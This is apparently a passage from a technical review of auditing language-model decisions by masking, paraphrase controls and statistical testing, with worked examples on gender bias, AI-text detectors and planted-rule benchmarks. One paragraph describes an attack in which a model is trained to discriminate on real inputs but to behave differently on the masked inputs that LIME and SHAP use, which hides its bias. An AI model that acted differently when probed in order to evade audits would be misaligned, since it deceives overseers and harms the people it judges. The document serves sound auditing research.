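Yang and colleagues compared the measures in a simulation that added random shifts of a known size to the Llama models' actual scores. The divergence detected moderate shifts reliably, while flip rates detected them hardly more often than chance. Flip rates miss changes too small to flip an answer, and they also work poorly when a model answers nearly every question the same way. The smaller model said "yes" to 99 of the 100 questions about resources, so almost no answers were close enough to flip. The simulation also drew each answer at random from its probabilities, which put flip rates at a further disadvantage that they would not have if the model always gave its most likely answer.

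A real example comes from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. The researchers gave 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses to two Qwen3 models and asked for the person's profession. They recorded the decision score, with positive values for "professor", and fitted the regression

Δ = β · d + error

Here Δ is the score of the gender-swapped biography minus the score of its paraphrase, and d is +1 if the swap made the person female and −1 if male. The estimate of β was about −0.5 for both models, so making a person female reduced the odds of "professor" by around 40 percent. The p-values were far below any usual threshold.

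Coding the two directions with opposite signs also helps remove effects of the editing itself. Suppose any gender swap lowers the score by 0.2 because the edited text reads a little awkwardly, and being female lowers it by 0.5 relative to being male. Swaps to female then change the score by −0.7 and swaps to male by +0.3. Half the difference between these is −0.5, the effect of gender.

In the larger Qwen3 model, the swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase. The scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so a shift of 0.5 could change very few answers. In a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the flip rate for the 8-billion-parameter model was no longer significant, but the divergence and the regression still clearly showed the bias. An experimenter who sees only the model's text output has to rely on flips and will need many more cases.

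### When an edit does not exceed the control

A result like the one for the smaller MedQA model does not show that gender has no effect, partly because the paraphrase may have changed the meaning. In an example from Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 paraphrased a short message from a patient whose arms ached after sneezing. The patient's question "Should I be worried?!" became "should I be worried or consider this urgent?", and the paraphrase added that the pain was not a sharp stab. Both additions could reasonably affect a decision about whether the patient needs a visit. The researchers acknowledge that changes of meaning make the control too strict, because the edit must then have a larger effect than a change in meaning, not just a change in wording.

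Most of their measures also ignore the direction of a change, so they can miss a consistent bias. Suppose paraphrases raise the score by 1 half of the time and lower it by 1 the other half, while changing the applicant to a woman always lowers it by 0.5. The average size of the change is larger for the paraphrases, so gender doesn't exceed the control. But over many applications the paraphrases have no net effect, while the gender change lowers the average score by 0.5. The MedPerturb reanalysis tested only the amount of change and the agreement between answers, so it can't rule out a small, consistent shift against one gender, which the regression used for the biographies could detect.

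The researchers also reanalysed DiscrimEval, a test of discrimination in decisions about people. Some demographic changes shifted a Llama model's log-odds by as much as 1, enough to move a probability from 50 to 73 percent, but none of the 14 demographic comparisons exceeded the paraphrase control after correction. This weakens the case that the model reacts specifically to race, gender or age. However, a model whose decisions depend so heavily on wording is still a poor choice for approving loans.

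A similar control is easy to add for weights from a reverse-correlation experiment. Harmless one-word changes elsewhere in the application, such as replacing "somewhat" with "fairly", measure the effect of substitution itself, just as hiding filler words measures the effect of damage. Replacing "nurse" with "waiter" should change the score more than these substitutions typically do. Repeating the swap in many applications would help, because reactions to wording should partly cancel out, while any consistent effect of "nurse" would remain.

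### Removing one feature by rewriting

Researchers with access to a model's internals can check how well rewriting isolates a feature. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) checks this in classifiers that judge whether a person or a language model wrote a text. A sparse autoencoder converts a network's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A language model writes a short description of each feature, such as "the word 'thorough'". The detector makes its decision by adding up weighted feature values.

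The researchers removed features in two ways. They set a feature to zero inside the detector and recorded the change in the detector's score. They also gave the feature's description to a Gemini model, which rewrote the text to remove only that feature, and recorded the change again. They tested six versions of the detector on 1,000 documents from each of two collections. One collection contained peer reviews of scientific papers, and the other contained texts on many subjects.

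| Collection | Rank correlation between the two effects | Features with the same sign |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 0.69 to 0.81 | 89 to 99% |
| Mixed subjects | 0.36 to 0.62 | 60 to 81% |

For peer reviews, the agreement is good enough that rewriting would usually identify the important features and their direction. For mixed subjects, the sign was wrong for about 20% to 40% of features, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures compare averages over many documents, so agreement on a single text may well be lower.

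The rewrites often changed more than they were meant to. For one detector on peer reviews, they moved the target feature by 0.74 on a normalised scale and the other features by 0.14. For one detector on mixed subjects, the figures were 0.25 and 0.22, so the target changed only slightly more than the other features. Many of the strongest features in peer reviews were single words or punctuation marks, which are probably easier to remove cleanly than a topic or a tone. But these unintended changes can't be the only cause of disagreement. Setting a feature to zero is like masking a word, whereas a rewrite puts something else in its place, so the two effects could differ even if every rewrite changed only its target.

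Dugan and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles a paraphrase control. When they asked Gemini only to make AI-written documents sound more human, at most 8.7 percent of the detectors' verdicts changed to "human". When they listed the active features and asked Gemini to remove the ones typical of AI, repeating this three times with an updated list, 60 to 100 percent changed. The detectors therefore seem to depend heavily on the listed features. However, the researchers didn't match the amount of editing, and three rounds may have changed more of the text than one.

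## Deciding how many trials are enough and which weights are real

A reverse-correlation experiment gives every word a weight, even if the model answers at random. Suppose none of the 200 words in a loan application affects the score, and the weights vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1. About nine words will still get weights beyond ±0.2, and the largest will usually be near 0.3. A reader who sees those words highlighted will probably find a way to explain them.

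Social psychologists have the same problem with faces. Their participants choose between two versions of a face with different random noise, for example the one that looks more trustworthy, and the experimenter averages the chosen noise into a classification image. Brinkman, Goffin and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the informational value of classification images*, warn that this always produces an image, and they propose a test called infoVal. It uses the image's length, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, which grows when a participant chooses consistently. The researchers compare this length with those of 10,000 simulated participants who choose at random between the same pictures:

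infoVal = (observed length − median random length) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median distance of the random lengths from their own median. A value above 1.96 counts as evidence of a real pattern.

Schmitz, Rougier and Yzerbyt (2019), in *Comment on "Quantifying the informational value of classification images"*, found that the test's published code left out the 1.4826 scaling factor and calculated the length differently from the formula. After correction, the test found a signal in 0.6 percent of participants who answered purely at random, instead of about 4 percent. But it also missed more real signals, detecting only 30 percent of participants who answered at random on three-quarters of the trials, down from 55 percent.

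### Where the chance variation comes from

Chance affects word weights in three ways. The experimenter draws the mask patterns at random, and another draw would give slightly different weights. The model may sample its answer, so it can approve a masked application on one call and refuse it on the next. The applications are also a sample, and "nurse" may have a different effect in the next 20 applications.

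Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates similar effects in benchmark tests:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance between repeated answers to one question

Averaging repeated answers reduces the second term, which Wang calls prediction noise. Rerunning the same questions neither reduces nor reveals the first term, data noise. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, and both always give the same answers. Every rerun will show the same two-point lead. But the choice of questions alone gives each result a standard deviation of about five points, so a new set could easily reverse the order.

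Noise measurements also depend on whether the experimenter measures one sentence or a whole dataset. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) compares how models respond to random spelling and word changes. If a researcher redraws the changes and measures how much a whole dataset's average moves, that movement shrinks as the dataset grows, so it partly reflects the dataset's size. Redrawing the changes to one fixed sentence avoids this.

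### Sending the same text twice

Vision scientists estimate an observer's internal noise by showing the same noisy picture twice. An observer without internal noise would always give the same answer. Ahumada (2001), in *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation*, turns the rate of agreement into a measure of that noise. Let the picture's random noise contribute e to the decision, with a variance of 1, and let internal noise add a variance of γ². The share of the variance that comes from the picture is then

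α² = 1 / (1 + γ²)

For a given e, the two answers are independent, so the probability of answering "no" twice is the square of the probability of answering "no" once. Ahumada averages this over all values of e and finds the γ that matches the observed agreement. For an observer with no preference for either answer, the result simplifies to

agreement = ½ + arcsin(α²) / π

so 67 percent agreement means that half of the variance comes from the picture.

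In one experiment, an observer looked for a faint striped pattern in noise and judged each picture twice. The two answers agreed for 72 percent of the pictures without the pattern and 76 percent of those with it. However, the observer gave one of the possible answers about 76 percent of the time in each condition, which alone would produce 63 percent agreement. Ahumada's calculation allows for this and attributes 39 percent of the variance to the picture when the pattern was absent and 56 percent when it was present. The two shares would be equal for a linear observer, so the repeated trials also showed that this observer was not linear.

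Internal noise reduces the expected size of the classification image by a factor of α, but not its random error. At a share of 39 percent, the experimenter therefore needs about 2.6 times as many trials as for a noiseless observer with the same error rate.

When a language model samples one of two answers at temperature T, it approves with probability 1/(1 + exp(−s/T)), where s is the decision score. This is equivalent to adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.8T to the score and approving if the total is above zero. If the service provides the score, the experimenter can use it directly and avoid this noise. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* takes a similar approach to longer outputs, generating a response once and then measuring its probability under each altered prompt.

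Repeated calls are necessary when the service returns only text or the model reasons before it answers. The experimenter can pick 100 masked texts at random and send each one twice, in separate conversations, at the temperature used in the main experiment. For graded scores, the variance due to sampling is

V_answer = average of (first score − second score)² / 2

Comparing answers text by text gives a much less noisy estimate than comparing the averages of whole runs. In a simulation by Wang with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate based on whole runs had about 500 times the variance of the text-by-text estimate.

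The repeated texts should be masked ones, because a model can be less consistent on damaged text. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026) had three models rate anxiety and depression from transcripts, and measured agreement between runs on a scale where 1 is perfect. Gemma-2-9B scored about 0.95 to 0.96 on both accurate transcripts and ones made by speech-recognition software. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.75 for anxiety and 0.82 for depression on accurate transcripts, and much lower on the speech-recognition ones.

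Setting the temperature to zero would make most repeated answers match, but words with small weights might then show no effect.

### The standard error of a weight

The weight of a word is the average score with the word minus the average score without it. With n trials and keep probability p, about np trials keep the word and n(1 − p) hide it. If the scores within each group have a standard deviation of σ, the variances of the two averages are σ²/(np) and σ²/(n(1 − p)). These add up, so the standard error of the weight is

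SE = σ / √(n p (1 − p))

With 400 trials, a keep probability of 0.5 and a spread of 1, the standard error is 1/√100, or 0.1. A word with no effect would get a weight at least that far from zero about a third of the time, so a measured weight of 0.1 is indistinguishable from zero. Halving the error takes four times as many trials. Even with 1,600 trials, a word with a true weight of 0.1 would pass the usual 5 percent significance test only about half the time.

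For an additive observer without answer noise, the keep probability doesn't affect the precision, because two effects cancel exactly. If the spread stayed at 1, the standard error would be lowest at a keep probability of 0.5 and would rise to 0.17 at 0.9 for the same 400 trials. But hiding fewer words also makes the scores vary less, which lowers the standard error.

If the experimenter can record only choices, σ is at most 0.5. With half of the texts approved and half of the words hidden, the standard error is 1/√n, which is 5 percentage points for 400 trials and 1 point for 10,000. Duwell and Greenberg, in *Novel Tailored Noise Accelerates Reverse Correlation Experiments*, say that vision experiments usually need 5,000 to 10,000 trials. Tavassoli, van der Linde and colleagues (2007) used eye tracking to collect a lot of data quickly, and could see which features their observers used after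 as few as 200 trials. With text, hiding whole sentences instead of single words can reduce the number of trials needed, because hiding more words at once usually changes the score more, unless their effects cancel out.

An experimenter with a fixed budget should spend it on new mask patterns instead of repeated calls. If she sends each of n masked texts k times and averages the answers, the squared standard error is

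SE² = (V_mask + V_answer / k) / (n p (1 − p))

where V_mask is the variance between masked texts. Suppose both variances are 0.5 and she can afford 400 calls. Using 400 different masks gives a standard error of 0.1, but using 100 masks four times each gives 0.16. Repeated calls are useful for measuring the answer noise, which takes only a small part of the budget. Benchmarks are different because the number of questions is fixed, so repeated answers are often the only way to gain precision.

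Regression can reduce the error by accounting for the other words, but each additional weight uses up roughly one trial. With 200 words and 400 trials, ordinary regression is more precise than simple averages only if the other words explain more than about half of the variance in the scores.

With sparse regression, such as the LASSO in ContextCite, the number of trials needed grows roughly with the number of important words times the logarithm of the total number of words, rather than with the total itself. When there are many trials per word, the LASSO shrinks every weight towards zero by about the same amount, and any weight smaller than that amount becomes zero. In the 200-word example, shrinking the weights by 0.3 would remove nearly all the false ones, but it would also reduce a weight of 0.5 to 0.2 and a weight of 0.25 to zero. A zero from the LASSO therefore means only that any effect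 was too small to detect. To get weights without this shrinkage, the experimenter can use half of her trials to select words and the other half to calculate their weights by simple averaging.

### Testing many words at once

A test that wrongly flags 5 percent of useless words will flag about ten in a 200-word application. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 200 words, the p-value must be below 0.00025, which requires a weight of about 3.7 standard errors instead of 2. The table shows how large a true weight must be for an 80 percent chance of detection, again with a keep probability of 0.5 and a spread of 1.

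| Trials | Standard error | Testing one word | Testing 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 6,400 | 0.025 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Testing 200 words instead of one takes about 2.6 times as many trials for the same chance of detection. An auditor who only wants to know about "nurse" should therefore name that word before running the experiment.

A permutation test can check which weights are real without a formula for the standard error. The experimenter shuffles the scores among the mask patterns, which breaks any connection between words and scores. She then recalculates all the weights, records the largest absolute value, and repeats this about a thousand times. A word passes if the absolute value of its original weight is larger than 95 percent of these maximums. Because each maximum is taken over all 200 words, the test already corrects for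 testing many words at once. If she sent a masked text more than once, she must keep its scores together when she shuffles.

The p-value from such a test is

p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as extreme as the real result) / (1 + number of shuffles)

The added ones ensure that p is never zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) found that many programs leave them out and so can return a p-value of zero, which passes any correction for multiple tests. With 500 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.002, so no word could pass a Bonferroni correction for 200 words. Passing would take at least 3,999 shuffles.

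The same shuffles can also test the whole set of weights at once, as infoVal does. In the 200-word example, the sum of the squared weights would be about 2 by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If every word had a true weight of 0.05, the expected sum would rise by 0.5, enough to notice, though probably no single word would pass the test of the largest weight. One word with a weight of 0.4 would raise the sum by only 0.16 but would probably pass that test. Brinkman and colleagues also suspected that infoVal might miss a strong effect confined to a few pixels.

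Published results can look quite different after correction. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, asked nine models a healthcare question with and without an instruction to play one of eight roles, such as a doctor or a comedian. Of the 72 comparisons, 18 had p-values below 0.05, where chance alone would produce about four. The roles evidently had some effect, but at most two comparisons could pass a Bonferroni correction for all 72, so these results are weak evidence about any particular model and role. Rauba and colleagues recommend this correction when testing many changes.

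### Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis

When a model writes free text, there may be no score to average. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* tests each word with a procedure called Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA), by the same three researchers:

1. GPT-4 suggests several synonyms for the word, as stand-ins for its nearest neighbours in meaning.
2. The program collects repeated responses to the original prompt and to each version with a synonym, at temperature 1. The sample code uses 40 responses per prompt.
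3. An embedding model converts each response into a list of numbers, and the program calculates how far apart the responses are.
4. The program computes the energy distance, E = 2A − B − C. A is the average distance between an original response and an altered one, while B and C are the average distances within each set.
5. A permutation test pools the responses, divides them at random into two new sets and recalculates E, 500 times in the sample code.
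6. The program averages E and the p-values over the synonyms and over every place where the word occurs.

If there are only two possible answers, and identical answers have distance 0 and different answers have distance 1, E equals twice the squared difference between the approval rates. A change from 50 to 70 percent gives 0.08. Even without any real change, 40 responses per prompt would give about 0.025 on average, because E is never negative, so the experimenter needs the permutation test to interpret it. With 40 responses per prompt, the test would detect the change from 50 to 70 percent less than half of the time.

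The distances are not independent. Forty original and 40 altered responses give 1,600 pairs between the sets, but each response belongs to 40 of them, so one odd response affects 40 distances. A test that treated the pairs as 1,600 separate observations would greatly overstate the evidence. The main DBSA test instead shuffles whole responses and recalculates the distances, which is valid because the 80 responses are interchangeable if the synonym has no effect. Rauba and colleagues say that shuffling the similarities would not be valid, but an alternative routine in the DBSA appendix appears to do this, so the main test is the safer choice.

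The sample code can also return a p-value of zero, because it doesn't add one to the numerator and denominator. Averaging over synonyms can hide an effect. If three synonyms have p-values of 0.001, 0.6 and 0.6, the average is 0.4, although a Bonferroni correction would give 0.003. An average of p-values also isn't generally a p-value. *Combining p-values via averaging* (2012) works out the corrections that different kinds of average need. For the ordinary average, *Testing with p\*-values* (2020) halves the usual threshold, from 0.05 to 0.025, if the tests may depend on each other in any way. DBSA also doesn't describe a correction for testing many words.

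In a medical example, none of the five highest-ranked words had a significant effect, and the researchers took this as confirmation that the model was stable. That conclusion is too strong, because the test may have missed real effects. They also compared the word rankings of seven models and found correlations between −0.07 and 0.44, with 0.14 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They interpret the low values as differences between models, but running the same model twice would show how much of the disagreement is due to chance. If GPT-4's rankings from two runs correlated at only 0.2, a correlation of 0.14 with GPT-3.5 would be little evidence that the models differ.

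DBSA is still useful for long responses with no obvious score, but it needs many model calls. With three synonyms per word, a 200-word application takes about 24,000 responses. Each response gives information about only one word, whereas every response in a masking experiment contributes to the weights of all 200 words.

### Shapley values from random answers

Shapley values add up to the difference in score between the full text and the empty one. They also give equal values to interchangeable words and zero to a word that never changes the score. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, examine whether these properties still hold when the model samples its answers.

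The sum fails first. In the "not good" example, the two Shapley values should add up to −2. The calculation uses the score of "good" alone twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the model is called separately for each use and returns 2 and then 2.4, the two scores don't cancel, and the Shapley values add up to −2.2.

Naudot and colleagues count the other two rules as satisfied, but only conditionally. A word gets a weight of zero if every measured score is the same with and without it. When answers are random, a word that has no effect will rarely meet that condition, so in practice it gets a small weight from noise.

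Storing the answer for each combination of words and reusing it restores all three rules and saves calls, but Naudot and colleagues warn that it can also make the model seem less random than it is. The Shapley values would add up exactly even if the stored answers were pure noise, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual weights are real. Averaging several calls makes the weights more stable but doesn't restore the exact sum if the program draws a new average each time. Storing one average per combination would restore it, though the experimenter would still have to report how much the individual answers varied.

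### From one application to many

All the standard errors so far describe one application. To make a claim about how a bank's model treats nurses in general, the experimenter has to treat the applications as the sample. Suppose she runs 400 trials on each of 20 applications, and the true weight of "nurse" varies between applications with a standard deviation of 0.3. If she treats the 8,000 trials as independent, she gets a standard error of about 0.022. The correct figure for the average weight is

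√((0.3² + 0.1²) / 20) = 0.071

which is three times as large. Doubling the number of trials per application would reduce it only to 0.069, while doubling the number of applications would reduce it to 0.05.

Resampling by text gives the right standard error without a formula. The experimenter draws 20 applications at random from her 20, with replacement, and keeps all the trials of each one together. She calculates the average weight, repeats the draw several thousand times, and uses the standard deviation of the averages as the standard error. *XU-RS* (2026), a study of which tokens affect a model's uncertainty, resamples by question in the same way. For each of 100 questions, it compares the effect of blanking out the highest-ranked token with the average effect of blanking out 20 randomly chosen ones, and it keeps the two results together when resampling.

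Many reverse correlation studies of faces combine the participants' choices into one image per group and then ask new people to rate the images. Cone and colleagues (2020), in *Type I Error Is Inflated in the Two-Phase Reverse Correlation Procedure*, found that this leads to too many false positives. *The Neglected C of Intercultural Relations* explains that the analysis ignores chance variation in the images, so the ratings can differ significantly even if the difference between the images is random.

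Comparing two versions of the same application removes much of the variation between texts. Wang shows that two models' scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, typically have to differ by 11 percentage points to be significant if the analysis ignores that both models answered the same problems. Pairing the results by problem and averaging over repeated answers reduces this to 2 to 4 points. An experimenter who replaces "nurse" with "waiter" can likewise subtract one score from the other within each application before averaging, which largely cancels out differences in income or debt between applicants.

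## Checking the weights against a known answer

A weight can be stable and statistically significant and still be wrong. Significance tests show only that repeating the experiment would give about the same number. If deleting "has" from a loan application breaks the grammar and lowers the approval score by 0.6, it will do so in every repeat, and more trials will only make the weight look more certain. A bug that reverses the sign of every weight will also produce the same wrong result each time.

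Developers can also produce misleading weights on purpose. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, describes an attack by Slack and colleagues on LIME and Kernel SHAP. Both methods query a model with unusual, partly masked inputs, so a developer can train a model to discriminate on real inputs but respond differently to the masked ones, and the weights won't reveal the discrimination.

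To catch errors in the estimated weights, the experimenter needs a case where she already knows which words drive the decisions. She knows this exactly if she programs a simulated observer herself, and fairly well if she plants a rule in a real model. Without either, she can still test whether the weights predict the model's responses to new texts.

### Running the procedure on a simulated observer

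A simulated observer is a small program that scores texts with weights the experimenter has chosen. She runs the experiment on it instead of the language model, using the same application, mask patterns, number of trials and analysis code. Then she compares the estimated weights with the ones she chose. If they don't match, the procedure would also fail on a language model that behaved the same way.

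The program should read the altered texts, not the mask patterns. This will expose mistakes in the step that writes the texts, such as a routine that replaces the first "nurse" but misses the second. It can also expose associations that an infilling model introduces. In an earlier example, one such association gave "bankruptcy" a false weight of −0.425. That weight would look like a discovery with a real loan model, but it is plainly an error when the simulated observer's weight for "bankruptcy" is known to be zero.

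A simulation also shows how accurate the weights are likely to be as a set. Suppose the true weights of 200 words have a standard deviation of 0.1, the experimenter hides half of the words on each trial, and the scores have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between true and estimated weights should be about

r = √(V / (V + SE²))

where V is the variance of the true weights and SE is the standard error of one weight. This gives 0.71 for 400 trials, 0.89 for 1,600 and 0.97 for 6,400. With 400 trials, half of the variation among the estimated weights is chance.

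The same approach helps with the letter task, where equal weights are the correct answer. Xue and colleagues used 200 sequences of 40 letters per condition. With that much data, the estimated weights for an observer that weights all letters equally would still scatter by about 0.08 times the standard deviation of the observer's answer noise. A kernel that varies no more than this gives no evidence of uneven weighting.

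After simulating a plain additive observer, the experimenter can simulate the problems she worries about. She can give the observer a threshold and record only its choices, add an interaction between words, as in "not good", or subtract a penalty for broken grammar. If the penalty alone reproduces the weights she got from the language model, broken grammar could explain those weights, and she needs to rule that out. But recovering a simulated observer's weights shows only that the procedure works for that kind of observer, and the language model may be a different kind.

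### Planting a rule by training

Borji and Lin planted a cross in pictures of digits to see whether their maps would find it. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, developed a version for text. They used short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. To each collection they added altered copies of some texts, about 20 percent of the original number, with made-up tokens such as "#0" and "#1" inserted at random places. One of three rules determined the label of each copy:

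- **Single token:** "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context:** the same, but only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and the one that comes first gives the label.

For the two-token rules, they also inserted single tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels. Otherwise a model might have learned to treat any text with a strange token as a special case.

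They then verified that the planted tokens determined the models' decisions. On new texts whose labels followed the rule, models trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7 percent, and models trained on the original data scored 50 percent. So the models trained on the mixed data had learned the rule, and nothing else in those texts could have revealed the label. Their accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points.

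The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for the long film reviews. For the two-token rules, a method that finds one token of each pair scores 0.5. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads text one token at a time.

| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
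| Gradient × input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

No method was best in every case. The size of the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in a token's embedding, worked very well for BERT, but for the LSTM it usually found only one token of a pair. A perfect score on single tokens didn't guarantee a good score on pairs. LIME was reasonably good in every case, and it is the only one of the four methods that an outsider could run on a commercial model.

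LIME's success depended on its settings. Its score for BERT on the ordered pair fell from 0.71 with 3,000 altered texts to 0.44 with 100. In the short reviews, replacing words with BERT's mask token instead of its unknown-word token lowered the score for the token in context from 0.88 to 0.62. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because the unknown-word token appeared when BERT was trained on the task, but the mask token didn't. Deleting words did worse on average than using either token. All these results come from a single training run per condition. Even a perfect score doesn't reveal the rule itself, since LIME can highlight both tokens of the ordered pair but can't show that their order determines the label.

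### Planting a rule by instruction

In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) ran a similar test on models newer than BERT and LSTMs. The five models had 0.8 to 27 billion parameters and were of a type that companies began releasing in September 2026, which returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Delaunay put the rule in the instructions, which stayed intact while the methods altered the text. For example, one rule was to class a routine medical note as an emergency if it contained "velvet". Without the rule, the models gave the emergency answer, "immediate", a probability below 0.02.

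The smallest model followed the rules in only 34 percent of tests, and the others in 88 to 97 percent. Delaunay compared the methods on the four smaller models, using only cases in which the model had followed the rule. The table shows the share of trigger words that each method ranked at the top.

| Rule | Tests | Leave-one-out | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger word | 22 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
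| Either of two words | 28 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Any of three words | 28 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Both of two words | 26 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| One trigger and one decoy | 24 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Redundant triggers caused most of the failures. If any of three words is enough to trigger the decision, one of them matters only when the other two are missing. With a keep probability of p, that happens in (1 − p)² of the masked texts, which is a quarter of them at 0.5 but only 1 percent at 0.9. Leave-one-out never creates such a text. LIME gives heavily masked texts little weight, which probably explains why it scored only slightly better than a random ranking's score of about 0.4. The 28 tests of this rule reuse 12 notes across models and question types, so they are not independent.

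Delaunay also used pairwise interactions to distinguish "any" rules from "both" rules. This was difficult with probabilities because they barely change when a model is nearly certain. Interactions calculated from log-odds recovered the full three-word rule in 89 percent of cases, compared with 57 percent for those calculated from probabilities. For the "both" rule, probabilities did slightly better, with 100 percent against 92 percent for log-odds.

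An auditor who can add to the instructions of a bank's model could plant a rule there, since this requires only a text interface. The planted effect should be small. In Delaunay's single-word cases, removing the trigger lowered the probability from about 0.98 to below 0.01, and a procedure that finds an effect this large may still miss a weight of 0.2. The auditor could tell the model to treat "velvet" as a slight advantage, measure the word's average effect by inserting it into separate applications, and then check whether the main experiment assigns it a similar weight.

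### Training on data without a rule

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, took the opposite approach and trained models on sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so there was no pattern to learn. One dataset mixed the word "table", the word "the" and full stops, another mixed full stops and commas, and a third put different punctuation marks in random order. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 successor, ten times each on every dataset. As expected, the models performed at about chance.

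For 1,000 test sequences per dataset, they recorded which token got the highest weight from each of six methods: LIME, Partition SHAP and four gradient-based methods. An unbiased method should give the highest weight to every position and every kind of token about equally often. They mainly measured how far each method was from this even spread, using the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This distance is 0 for an even spread and would be 0.92 for a method that always gave the highest weight to the first of the 20 positions. They also used it to compare training runs with each other and to compare the six methods on the same type of model.

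The preferences were sometimes strong. For full stops and commas, the plain gradient had a position score of 0.53 with BERT and 0.66 with ModernBERT, where it strongly favoured the beginning. LIME's scores were 0.23 and 0.07, respectively. ModernBERT generally had weaker preferences for positions than BERT but stronger ones for particular tokens. On the same type of model, a method's average distance from the other five ranged from 0.06 to 0.51 for positions and from 0.02 to 0.54 for tokens.

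In a second experiment, the models decided whether a text described a cause and its effect. Each text had three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and the data included every trio in all six orders. The models classified nearly all the texts correctly. If position doesn't matter, the highest-weighted word should come from each place in the text equally often. With BERT, it came from the last sentence slightly too often. With ModernBERT, the position score on causal texts was 0.01 for LIME and 0.11 for Partition SHAP.

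The methods gave different results for the same models, so the models can't be the only source of these preferences. Identifying which method is wrong is harder. Random labels guarantee that the data contain no rule, but a network trained on them may still respond most to the first token, and a correct method would then highlight it. Kamp and colleagues suggest that the method that differs most from the others is the least reliable, because it also always had the strongest preference for particular positions. This link is partly automatic, since if most methods spread their choices evenly, one that doesn't will be far from the rest.

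Methods can also disagree because they measure different quantities. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They recommend that researchers check that both methods explain the same output, divide the text into the same units and represent a missing word in the same way before calling a low correlation a disagreement. Researchers should also rerun each method with more samples.

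### Predicting responses to new texts

The weights predict how the model's score changes when the text changes, so an experimenter can test them even if she doesn't know the right answer. She sets some altered texts aside, fits the weights to the others, and compares the scores they predict for the texts she set aside with the model's actual scores. Kang and colleagues tested SPEX this way.

Their new texts came from the same perturbation scheme as the ones used for fitting, so wrong weights can easily pass the test. Broken grammar lowers the scores of the new texts too, so an inflated weight for "has" predicts them well. Interactions cause a similar problem. In the "not good" review, a keep probability of 0.1 gives "good" a weight of +1.65 and "not" a weight of −0.85. These weights explain about 76 percent of the variance in the scores of new texts masked at the same rate. They also predict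 that removing "good" from the intact review would lower the score by 1.65, but removing it raises the score by 1.5.

A more demanding test is to use the weights to predict responses when the text is altered in a different way. Weights estimated by deleting half of the words should also predict the effect of hiding a tenth of them, replacing words with a typed placeholder, or removing a whole sentence. The prediction for a sentence is the sum of its words' weights. The best test uses the kind of change that the conclusion is about, such as the edits an applicant might make. Weights from masking can't predict the effect of new words, however, because they cover only the words in the original text.

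Randomness in the model's answers limits how well any weights can predict them. If it accounts for half of the variance, even perfect weights explain only the other half. Weights that predict well under the original scheme and badly under the new one may still describe the model correctly, but only for the original kind of text.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a similar definition of faithfulness. The weights must predict the effects of a stated family of changes within a tolerance, and the model's training must have covered inputs changed in that way. Most commercial models are not trained on half-deleted loan applications, so weights estimated from such inputs would not count as faithful for those models, however well they predicted.

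### Removing the top-ranked words

Many studies test faithfulness by removing the highest-weighted words and measuring how far the model's confidence falls. *DMDIntel* (2026), for example, replaces top-ranked tokens with spaces and reports that its method came first or second on every model and dataset. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* uses tests that delete sentences and states their underlying assumption, that removing highly weighted inputs should make the original output less likely.

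This is a prediction test under a single scheme, and it favours methods that remove words in the same way. If the test deletes one word, no method can score higher than leave-one-out, because its weight is exactly the drop that the test measures. In the example with the broken grammar, deleting "has" lowers the score by 0.6 and deleting "steady" lowers it by 0.5. A method therefore scores higher if it ranks "has" first, although the true weight of "has" is zero.

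Pham and colleagues found this effect when they compared deletion with infilling, and Delaunay's results fit the same pattern. Delaunay's test removed up to half of the words at once. Leave-one-out had the smallest drop of the four methods in all four comparisons. The other three methods calculated their weights from texts with many words missing, but they also used far more queries, which may explain part of the difference.

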